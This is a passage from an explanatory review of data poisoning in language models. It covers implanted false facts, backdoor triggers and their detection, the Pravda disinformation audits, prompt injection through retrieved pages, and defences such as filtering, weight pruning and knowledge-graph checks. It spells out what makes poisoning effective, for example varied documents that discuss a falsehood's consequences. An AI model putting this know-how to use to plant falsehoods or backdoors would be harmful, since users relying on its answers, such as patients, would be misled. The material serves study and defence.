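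## What the false fact does beyond the direct question

Most of the experiments described so far used direct probes, but people often rely on a fact without asking about it. A doctor might have a model draft a treatment plan that includes both drugs from the rare pair, and never ask whether they interact. Tian and Rizoiu found that a direct probe often does not predict what a model does with a false fact in another task.

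### A guessing game about capitals

The researchers further trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion weights, on short statements about capitals. For each targeted country, the poisoned models trained on 1,000 statements naming a false capital, while the matched controls trained on 1,000 true statements in the same positions. Each model then played a guessing game that had not appeared in its training.

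The game uses a board of eight city cards: the true capital, the false one and six others. The model does not see the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the country's capital is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers. On this invented board, the country is France and the poison named Berlin:

| Is the capital of France one of these? | Answer if Paris | Answer if Berlin |
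|---|---|---|
| 1. Paris, Rome, Oslo, Cairo | Yes | No |
| 2. Berlin, Rome, Lisbon, Cairo | No | Yes |
| 3. Paris, Berlin, Oslo, Lisbon | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Vienna, Oslo, Lisbon, Cairo | No | No |
| 5. Paris, Rome, Vienna, Lisbon | Yes | No |
| 6. Berlin, Rome, Vienna, Oslo | No | Yes |
| 7. Paris, Berlin, Vienna, Cairo | Yes | Yes |

Only questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 separate the two cities. If the model gets the other three right and answers one of these four as though the capital were Berlin, the rule still picks Paris. If it answers three or four that way, the rule picks Berlin. If it answers two that way, Paris and Berlin tie with a third city. For example, a model that says yes whenever a list contains either city answers yes to all four questions, which fits Rome equally well because Rome is on all four lists. The model's confidence breaks the tie, so a mixture of true and false answers can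 make the rule pick a city named in neither the true statements nor the poison.

To turn the model's probabilities into answers, the researchers let ℓ(S) be the log probability of "true" minus that of "false" when the question names the group of cities S. They also asked about the four cities left out, S′, and calculated

p = σ( ½ [ℓ(S) − ℓ(S′)] )

As before, σ gives a number between 0 and 1, and the answer counts as yes if p is at least 0.5. Subtracting the second term cancels any general tendency to answer "true".

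On direct probes, the poisoned models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time, but in the game they picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the matched controls did. The table shows five of the eight models.

| Model | False capital on direct probes | False card in the game, control → poisoned | True card in the game, control → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
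| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear, 48 billion | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The poison pushed models somewhat toward the false capital in particular. When an unpoisoned small Qwen model chose wrongly, it picked the false capital 14% to 19% of the time, close to the one in seven expected by chance. Poisoned models did so 33% to 37% of the time. However, the rise in false choices explains only part of the drop in accuracy, especially in Gemma, which lost 26.4 points of accuracy but chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often.

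Mixed answers like those in the Rome example account for part of the difference. Poisoning lowered the smallest Qwen model's accuracy from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions that distinguish the two capitals, but slightly improved it on the others. In a separate run with less poison, Gemma's accuracy fell on both kinds of question, which suggests that it had become worse at the game in general.

These were very heavy doses. False statements made up about 35% of the training tokens for the small Qwen models. The statements also came from a few sentence templates similar to the direct probes, so a model could do what the probe required by learning how one kind of sentence ends.

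### Facts that pass the probe

A poisoned model could also answer the direct probe correctly for a country and still pick the false card in the game. With 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, two small Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 tests. On some boards, the control picked the true card and the poisoned model picked the false one. The smaller model had 63 such boards, 26 of them about countries for which it had passed the probe. The larger model had 18, and 12 of them were about countries for which it had passed.

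The probe missed these cases because it recorded only which capital was more probable, and not by how much. In the smaller model, the true capital's average lead on the facts that passed had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log probability per token, so the true capital was only about 16% more probable than the false one.

The wording of a request can also determine whether the false fact affects the answer. Tian and Rizoiu asked poisoned models with 1.5 billion weights for the currency or continent of a country's capital. When asked only for the currency of Chile's capital, one model correctly gave the Chilean peso. When asked to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then gave the euro. Across 231 questions, the models gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when they named the capital first and once when they answered directly. Only four prompts, all from one model, passed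 the researchers' strict checks that the model had the necessary knowledge, so the results show that the effect can happen but not how common it is. They also suggest that a false fact may have more chances to affect the answer when a model writes out its reasoning.

### Retraining on true statements

Retraining a poisoned model on true statements corrected its answers to direct comparisons but not its choices in the card game. The researchers replaced every true statement about 11 capitals in the training text of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights with a false one, then trained the model on the true statements for 2,048 updates. Afterwards it passed the probe, preferring the true capital on 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons, but it picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Controls that had never trained on the false statements picked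 the right card in 88.4% of games after the same retraining.

The poisoned models scored 81.1% to 93.5% in the game before the correction, so most of the loss came from retraining the poisoned models. The abstract describes this as a correction that restores the fact but not the decisions built on it, which misleadingly suggests that the poison had ruined the decisions and the correction failed to repair them.

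The corrected models picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so their wrong choices don't reveal a hidden belief in the false capitals either. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was right and 49.0% of those where it was wrong, which is close to guessing. They had lost the ability to answer this kind of question, even though they could still complete a sentence about the capital.

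This result comes from one model and three runs, each with a different set of 11 capitals. The researchers planned to test three models on three kinds of fact, but six of the nine combinations failed at the start because the unpoisoned models could not play the game well enough. In two of the remaining three, retraining also damaged unpoisoned models, so they could not attribute the damage to poison.

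A second version of the experiment kept the true statements in the corpus and added false ones beside them, which is closer to what happens on the web. Retraining changed the poisoned models' score only from 88.8% to 82.7%, and the difference from the controls changed direction between runs. The corrected models still had a much smaller lead for the true capital than the controls did. The near-total loss may therefore require a corpus that no longer contains the true statements. A rare fact with only a few supporting documents is closer to that condition than a common one.

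Capitals are common facts, and the game may turn out differently for rare ones. A model has learned many facts about Paris that fit with its being a capital, and these may keep its answers in the game close to the truth. It has learned little about a rare drug interaction, so a false version might affect its decisions more. But it might also have fewer ways to connect the false version to anything else, which would limit the damage. Neither possibility has been tested directly.

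### A story that outlasted its number

Tian and Rizoiu also studied a real falsehood. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had actually taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people for various fire offences, and had charged 24 people over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. The posts overstated the number of arsonists and described cautions as arrests.

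The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages based on the posts, mixed into 256,000 tokens of other text. (The model is listed as Qwen3.5 in the main text but as Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion weights, in the appendix.) For comparison, they trained it on corrected versions of the passages or on neutral text, with three runs of each. They then asked the trained models for summaries, opinions and short briefings about the fires.

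After training on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers stated that people had been arrested for arson, compared with three after the corrected posts and one after neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 were responses to prompts that did not mention arson. Only seven gave the figure as 183 and others gave 13 or 133, so an auditor searching for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers. The three runs produced five, two and eight false answers out of 12 each.

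Another experiment varied the number and the wording separately. When the passages said "arrests for arson", 58.3% of answers repeated that claim if the passages gave the correct number, 24, and 66.7% did if they gave 183. When the passages gave 183 but described the people as charged, no answers mentioned arrests for arson. The false account therefore came from the wording, and correcting only the number would not have removed it.

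The researchers also tested decisions that depended on the number. They asked how many people police had charged with deliberately lighting fires, then checked whether the answer exceeded 50 or 100. The true number exceeds neither. Between an early checkpoint and the end of training, replies of 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96, mostly because the model now answered 133.

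The poison does not explain all of these errors. Models trained on neutral text also often answered 133 and ended with 68 wrong decisions, while those trained on the corrected posts ended with 48. None of the final models gave the true number. The models seem not to have known the charge count reliably in the first place, so it resembles long-tail knowledge more than the capitals do.

### Spread into unrelated answers

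A newly learned text can also change answers on subjects it never mentions. *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords for colours, places, jobs or foods. After learning a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

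The researchers measured this spread, which they call priming, with the score

S = average over X of [ P_after(w | X) / P_before(w | X) ]

Here w is the keyword and X is an unrelated opening on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is". The formula compares the model's probabilities before and after it learns the text. A score of 10 means the keyword became ten times as probable on average, though a word that started out very improbable could still be rare.

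The best predictor of spread was how surprising the keyword was in the original text. Learning the text usually caused noticeable spread when the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in 1,000 before training, and very little when the probability was higher. The pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, during both fine-tuning and continued pre-training, and after as few as three presentations spaced 20 training steps apart. Each step used only eight examples, so the text made up a much larger share of the training data than a web page does in pre-training.

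To test whether surprise caused the spread, Sun and colleagues rewrote 48 of the texts that spread most. The new versions introduced the unusual idea through intermediate steps, which made the keyword less surprising. The median spread fell by 75% in PaLM 2, which still learned the original text, and by about half in Gemma and Llama.

The linear memory predicts some of this, just as it predicted the spread of damage from Nvidia to AMD. A surprising word produces a large correction, and two sentences about colours probably have overlapping keys. But the account is incomplete. In PaLM 2, spread grew with memorisation of the text, while in Gemma and Llama it did not, and the researchers say they have not found the mechanism.

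For an attacker, spread is mostly a disadvantage, because odd answers about unrelated subjects may reveal the poison. A false claim that two drugs are safe together would probably spread little, since "safe" is an unsurprising word in a text about medicines. A text recommending an unlikely drug by name would be more likely to spread. Both predictions are inferences from texts about colours, places, jobs and foods.

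### False facts under challenge

A model might stop repeating a shallow falsehood when a user questions its answer. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly models hold implanted facts. They wanted to find out whether developers could make AI safer by implanting facts, so they tried to make the facts hold as firmly as possible.

For each of 24 false facts, they had a language model write tens of thousands of varied documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, as if the fact were true. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3, an assistant with 70 billion weights, on 40,000 of these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

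The model used most of these false facts in tasks that did not ask about them. When the researchers asked it for control code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, its answers were more consistent with the false temperature than the true one. Even after they told it that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, its agreement with the false facts fell only slightly. In four-turn debates, when a second model pointed out contradictions, the poisoned model often defended the falsehood with details from its training documents.

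Instructions to think longer and look for contradictions barely helped either in a test of six facts with Qwen3, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. This held for up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In one example, the model's reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F.

Obvious falsehoods were more fragile. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A test that asked for such a criticism would have missed the poison. Across the 24 facts, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer explained roughly 60% of the variation in how well the fact took hold on most tests.

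This matters for long-tail knowledge because a false statement about an obscure subject seldom looks absurd. The most similar statements in the study were plausible but false claims about recent events, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. These claims became firmly embedded in the models. The researchers also trained classifiers to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements using the model's internal activity. The classifiers caught most of the implausible facts, but they missed three of the five in this category and every false fact about events after the model's training data ended.

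In the capitals game, by contrast, the false fact seldom affected the decision. The training text may explain the difference. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of a single description, the model repeated the false fact about as reliably when asked directly, but applied it much less in other tasks. The capital statements were far more repetitive than those paraphrases. An attacker who wants a falsehood to affect decisions would therefore need documents that state it and discuss its consequences.

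It would also take many documents, since facts typically began to take hold after between 2,000 and 10,000 of them, or one to five million tokens. These figures come from fine-tuning with no later training to weaken the effect, so they are weak evidence of how many documents pre-training would require. Changing the apparent credibility of the people and institutions named in the documents made little difference.

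A false fact was much weaker when the researchers stated it in the model's instructions instead of training the model on it. The model used the fact in tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Pages found by live search also reach a model through its prompt, so their falsehoods may be easier to dislodge than those in the weights, though the user has to know to challenge them.

### State media and political answers

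An experiment on government media shows a wider effect on a model's answers. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* describes three versions of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, each further pre-trained on a different set of Chinese text. One used state-scripted news, another used other state-controlled media, and the third used general web text from CulturaX. The researchers asked each version political questions about China in Chinese and compared its answers with those of a model without the extra training.

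After training on only 6,400 scripted documents, the new model gave the more pro-government answer in roughly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean the training had no effect. The general web text also made answers more favourable, but to a lesser extent, so part of the shift came from additional training on any Chinese text. The effect spread to prompts in other languages and was strongest in languages with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

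The change in this experiment certainly came from the weights, because the researchers altered nothing else. But they measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were false, and the experiment involved no real users. They also concentrated the state media in a short period of training, whereas such text is only a small part of the Chinese documents in CulturaX.

### The dispute over Pravda

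Tracing an answer to its source is much harder for chatbots already in public use. The best-known case is the Pravda network, whose pages have reached Common Crawl. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, describe the network as infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data" by flooding search results and web crawlers. Some coverage turned this into a claim about training, as in Meduza's headline *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). But the chatbots could have found the claims by live search, so the 33% figure doesn't measure poisoning of their weights.

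*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a second audit, reported a very different figure. On April 22, 2025, the researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, repeating each to allow for random variation. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, though about a third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

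The two audits used different chatbots and mostly different questions, which could explain much of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, choosing obscure questions and counting claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. The last criticism is hard to assess because, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, NewsGuard counted debunking separately: 33.5% of answers repeated the claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive.

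Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids. All 34 came from narrow prompts, either NewsGuard's or the researchers' own questions based on details that only Pravda had published. Prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. They argue that if the network had successfully manipulated the models, its influence should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

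That argument works against a claim of general influence, but not against long-tail poisoning. If false documents work best where few true ones exist, an attacker should succeed on narrow questions and almost nowhere else. Data voids are also compatible with deliberate manipulation, because someone can set out to fill a void. Riddle Russia, which publishes analysis of Russian affairs, likewise concludes that the two sets of findings do not contradict each other. The better evidence against deliberate targeting is that Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not other media have covered the subject.

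Judging by these figures, data voids probably do not explain most of the false answers. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood, but nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Gemini's errors must therefore have come from something else, perhaps its weights, other web pages or a tendency to accept whatever a question assumes. The study acknowledges that it did not test alternative explanations, so it cannot distinguish between these. Repeating the prompts with search switched off would be a simple first step.

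A cited link shows that the chatbot found the page by search. This applies to the Copilot answers, and probably to the ChatGPT and Gemini answers in DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, which contained Pravda material and listed sources. None of these investigations measured whether readers believed the answers or acted on them. Alyukov and colleagues think ordinary users are unlikely to see such claims, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards would have to fail.

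A more recent test was reassuring about chatbots that search the web. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes one question, which asked why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June. The models' training data is unlikely to have covered an event that recent, so this question mainly tested how chatbots handle pages they find online.

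Publishers continue to aim material at chatbots. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a fake American think tank, which an advertising firm created with Israeli government money. The site published about a hundred reports and more than half a million words in nine days. The column warns that such text becomes a permanent part of a model's training data, but gives no evidence that it changed any model. The experiments on forgetting suggest that the text's effect could fade even if a developer trained on it.

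### An invented eye disease

Chatbots have also described "bixonimania", a made-up eye disease, as real. This is an extreme case of a data void, because nobody had written about the disease before its inventor did.

However, a chatbot that confidently describes the disease may have learned the name in training, found it by live search, or simply elaborated on a question that assumed the disease existed. Switching search off would rule out live search, and asking about an invented disease that nobody had published would show how often the model elaborates on a made-up name. There would be good evidence that the falsehood was in the model's weights only if the model described the disease as it was published, without search and without hints in the question.

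A person with a real eye complaint might accept the invented diagnosis and delay treatment. But a false description is not evidence that this has happened to anyone, just as the harmful passages in the medical experiments were not evidence that patients were injured.

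## Detection and prevention

Defences against poisoning act before training, during training or on the finished model. Researchers designed most of them for backdoors, altered images or widely known subjects. Nobody seems to have tested one on facts supported by a small, known number of documents, so claims about how well they protect such facts are mostly inferred from how they work.

### Fingerprints and delayed snapshots

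Carlini and colleagues proposed a countermeasure for each of their two attacks. The publisher of a dataset can guard against changed images on lapsed domains by supplying a cryptographic hash with each address. The hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the image's content. Anyone who downloads the image recalculates the hash and discards the image if the two hashes differ. The check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing by a website.

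A matching hash shows only that the content has not changed since the publisher recorded the hash. Poisoned web pages are usually false from the start, so they would pass this check.

For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, so that an attacker cannot time an edit, or holding back recent edits until trusted moderators have had time to revert the bad ones. Both defences protect closely watched articles better than obscure ones, because they depend on someone noticing the error. If a snapshot takes 24 hours and copies each article at a random moment, a false edit that lasts an hour has about a 4% chance of being copied, but one that nobody notices is certain to be. Even a delay of several months would not have kept out the invented Russian history, since those articles stood for years.

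### Comments, sources and page histories

Graf and colleagues suggest three changes to how developers process web pages, but tested none of them. The first is to separate visitors' comments from the main text and either remove them or filter them more strictly. Removing all comments would block the simulated attack, however rare the fact, but it would also discard genuine discussion, which may be much of the existing text on some obscure subjects.

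They also suggest flagging or giving less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account. Filtering by source can block whole sites as well as comments. For example, a developer could exclude every site in the Pravda network. But strict filters harm rare facts more than common ones. If a filter discarded half of all pages, the common drug interaction in the invented example would still have 10,000 supporting documents, while the rare one would have only ten.

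The remaining suggestion is to compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as risky. Busy pages gain honest comments all the time, so this would produce many false alarms. It would also miss falsehoods on new websites, which have no earlier copies to compare against.

WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found, so website owners could make mass commenting much harder by requiring accounts or limiting how fast people can post on WordPress sites. An attacker who needs only a few dozen documents about one obscure fact could still post them slowly by hand.

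Goh and colleagues recommend that developers of medical models document where their data came from and how they filtered it. They compare this to the rule that drug makers disclose the origin of their ingredients. Such records would help a developer trace a known falsehood to its source and find other documents from the same place, although they do not show which statements are false.

### Duplicates and quality filters

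Removing duplicates can stop an attack that repeats the same page, but in the simulation by Graf and colleagues it did not change how many planted comments survived. The filter compared whole documents, and each comment was on a different page.

Deduplication could even weaken the support for a rare fact. Some of the 20 supporting documents in the drug example are copies of a regulator's notice, and a filter might reduce those copies to one. Fifty false documents, each worded differently, would all remain. Quality filters do not correct this imbalance because they score documents on form rather than accuracy.

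### Pruning the changes to the weights

Other defences alter training itself. In their 2024 experiments with absurd facts, Sun and colleagues erased nearly all of what a model had learned about them. Every 500 steps of fine-tuning, they compared the weights with those from 500 steps earlier, kept the largest 15% of the changes and undid the rest. For each weight,

new value = old value + m × change

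where m is 1 if the change is among the largest 15% and 0 if it is not. They made the same cut to the total change at the end of training. The model's accuracy on the keywords of the absurd facts fell to almost zero, while its performance on the main fine-tuning task hardly suffered. This worked whether the false text made up one example in 50 or one in 1,600.

The main task probably produced the largest changes, and the false text smaller ones, because the main task supplied nearly all the examples. But a true fact that appears in only a few documents should also produce small changes. The researchers did not check whether the model had lost rare true facts, so this defence could worsen its long-tail knowledge.

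In a 2025 study of how new text spreads into unrelated answers, Sun and colleagues discarded the largest 8% of the changes that training on the text made to a model's weights. This reduced the median spread by 96% in PaLM 2, while the model still remembered the inserted text and predicted Wikipedia articles as well as before. Results for Gemma and Llama were similar, though the researchers cannot yet explain why the method works.

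The two studies seem to contradict each other, because keeping only the largest 15% of changes preserved the inserted text in the later study. The dose may explain this difference. In the later study, the inserted text made up one in eight examples for at least 20 steps in a row, so many of the largest changes probably came from that text.

### Rewriting surprising text

The other method in the 2025 study, which Sun and colleagues call the "stepping-stone" strategy, rewrites a text to make its keyword less surprising. In their comparison, this reduced spread more than plain rewording or adding the text's logical consequences did. The overall reduction of 50% to 95% that they claim covers both this method and the pruning.

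Neither method removes a false fact. Sun and colleagues wanted models to learn new text without side effects, so they counted it as a success when the model still remembered the text. If that text is poison, the model still gives the false answer, and defenders lose the side effects that might have alerted them. Rewriting would also have little effect on a claim that two drugs are safe together, because its wording is already unsurprising.

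### Benchmarks and direct probes

Once training is over, a developer can only test the model or check its answers. Benchmarks are unlikely to include any particular rare fact. Testing the model on the fact directly works only if someone thinks to do it, and a model that answers correctly may still make decisions based on the falsehood.

A developer could test the model on every fact in a database instead of guessing which ones to check. Testing all 59,705 medical facts that Yi and colleagues collected would be manageable. However, models get many rare facts wrong without any poisoning. If a model answered 30% of the 52,297 rarest ones correctly, it would give about 36,600 wrong answers, and a single one caused by poisoning would be hard to identify. The developer could still correct the errors without knowing their cause, but only for facts in the database.

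### Searching for a hidden trigger

Some tools try to detect tampering in a model when the defender doesn't know what the attacker changed. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoors into about 800 models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights and tested ways to recover the triggers. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

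The simplest method worked best. The researchers inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into some 150 test prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. They had added the real trigger to the list and tried each candidate at the position where they had placed the trigger in training. A real defender would know neither the trigger nor its position. Under these conditions, the trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Three methods that searched for a trigger from scratch never found it, and instead produced strings that got past the model's safeguards in other ways.

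To separate real triggers from those other strings, Hughes and colleagues looked at the weights. Let B be the strength of a behaviour inside the model, such as its tendency to refuse. B depends on both the weights and the input, and the researchers measured how strongly the two interact with a number σ₁. They then calculated

ρ = σ₁ with the candidate string / σ₁ without it

A planted trigger bypasses the model's usual way of refusing, which lowers ρ. Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.80 removed most false leads and kept nearly all the real triggers.

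These tools offer little help with false facts, which the study did not test. Its closest case was a set of models that wrote negatively about Elon Musk whenever his name came up. This attack has no added trigger, and the researchers describe it as invisible to anyone who does not already suspect the target. A rare false fact is even harder to find. A defender who suspects a particular drug interaction can ask the model about it, but without a suspect they would have to ask about every pair, which for 2,000 drugs means about two million questions. They could automate the questions but would still need the right answers to check the model's replies.

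Hughes and colleagues also found that some backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, differed by up to 10% from those of matched controls. They suggest that a defender could treat unusual scores as a warning. But the defender they describe has no clean model to compare against, and scores rose after some attacks and fell after others. The poison also made up 1% to 10% of the fine-tuning data, whereas a few documents about one drug interaction would probably not affect the score at all.

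Removing parts of the finished model did not reliably eliminate backdoors either. Removing half of the attention heads or feed-forward layers made backdoors that disabled refusals much weaker, but backdoors that changed the tone of an answer weakened only about as much as the model's general ability. After the most severe cuts, the model's MMLU score was no better than chance, but the negative tone appeared more often than before.

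### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues took a different approach in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They left the poisoned model as it was and checked its answers against a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form of subject, relation and object. Theirs contained 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 facts, which its makers had extracted automatically from the biomedical literature. The check has four steps:

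1. GPT-4 reads the model's answer and turns each medical claim into a triple, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache".
2. A small language model trained on PubMed searches finds the closest concepts and relation in the graph. This lets "lung cancer" match "lung carcinoma".
3. The software looks for the resulting triple in the graph. If it is there, the claim counts as true, and if not, as false.
4. If the original claim contained a negation, the software reverses the verdict. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" matches a triple that is missing from the graph, so the result changes from false to true.

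The researchers measured how well this identified harmful passages:

precision = harmful passages flagged / all passages flagged

recall = harmful passages flagged / all harmful passages

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages (recall), and 80.3% of its warnings were correct (precision), which gives an F1 of 85.7%.

These figures look less good beside the screen's overall accuracy of 78.1%. Together, they imply that the screen flagged about 56% of the harmless passages. Let h be the share of passages that were harmful. The screen missed 8.1% of these, or 0.081h of all passages. With a precision of 80.3%, its false alarms came to 0.919h × 0.197 / 0.803, or 0.225h. These errors make up 21.9% of all passages, so h is about 0.71. False alarms were then 16% of all passages, and harmless passages were only 29%.

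The test had so many harmful passages that a screen that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 83%. In normal use, harmful answers should be much less common. If 50 answers in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the screen would catch 46 of them but also flag about 530 harmless ones, so only about one warning in 13 would be correct.

The supplement also reports results for manually extracted triples. By the same calculation, these imply false alarms on about 22% of harmless passages, so better extraction might help a lot. The passages came from small models that had learned little medicine, and the false-alarm rate could differ for a modern assistant.

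### When the graph lacks the true fact

The screen treats a fact as false if it is missing from the knowledge graph, which is a particular problem for long-tail knowledge. In an idealised test, Alber and colleagues took true statements directly from the graph and made false ones by shuffling their parts. Precision was 100% and recall was 98.8%. The matching therefore works very well when the graph contains every true fact, but no real graph is that complete.

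They also tried a second graph, based on the UMLS, a US government collection of medical vocabularies. This graph has so few relations of the right kind that nothing in it connects appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. Recall rose to 94.5%, but only because the screen now flagged almost everything. The same calculation as before implies that it flagged about 92% of harmless passages.

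For the rare drug interaction, a gap in the graph can reverse the verdict:

| Claim in the model's answer | Interaction is in the graph | Interaction is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The drugs interact (true) | Accepted | Rejected |
| The drugs do not interact (false) | Rejected | Accepted |

If the interaction is missing, the rule for negations implies that the screen will flag the correct warning and approve the false reassurance, though Alber and colleagues did not report testing such a case. The result could differ with other wording. "Safe together" contains no negation, so the verdict would depend on which relation the software ranked closest.

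The safest change would be to add a third verdict, "unknown", for claims the graph does not cover. This would avoid approving false claims by default, but the unknown claims would have to be checked by a person or against another source, and many would be about rare facts.

Knowledge graphs can also contain errors. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, investigated whether someone could use machine-written text to corrupt graphs built from medical papers. A false paper might have more influence on a rare relation than on a common one, because a rare relation may depend on only a few papers.

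### Answering from trusted sources

An assistant can search for reliable documents before answering and base its answer on them, instead of checking the answer afterwards. This relies less on the model's memory. It suits rare facts well because pre-training may need many documents to teach a fact, but a search has to find only one, such as the regulator's notice about the rare drug interaction.

Alber and colleagues tested retrieval on their vaccine model with a poison rate of 0.001%. For each prompt, they searched 23 million PubMed abstracts and put the closest match in front of the prompt. Neither this nor an instruction to follow the best medical evidence significantly reduced harmful answers. They also fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers, which did not significantly improve it.

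This is weak evidence against retrieval. The search returned only nine different abstracts, and an abstract that resembles the prompt may not answer the question. The researchers also acknowledge that the models had no instruction tuning and so had not learned to use a document in the prompt. A modern assistant might do much better, but it might also answer from its weights instead of the document, because Slocum and colleagues found that falsehoods trained into a model persisted more than claims in its prompt.

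Retrieval from the open web can also fail, because a search about an obscure subject may return mainly the attacker's pages. Chatbots have cited Pravda on narrow questions, for example. Restricting the search to trusted sources prevents most of this, but those sources may contain nothing on a very rare fact. The assistant should then say that it found no evidence, because an answer from memory could again be affected by any poison in the weights.

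Retrieved pages can contain instructions as well as false facts. Goh and colleagues warn that an attacker can hide commands in a web page or an imported clinical note, and that the model may follow them. For systems that search or act on their own, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes this as often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. It recommends checking where retrieved text came from and isolating the system that processes it.

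For decisions with serious consequences, Goh and colleagues want a person to approve the model's proposal. In one example, an assistant prepares changes to a patient's medication, and a clinician must confirm them before they take effect. A clinician would probably notice a false claim about a common drug, but few will know a rare drug interaction from memory. They would need to look it up in a source independent of the model before approving the change.
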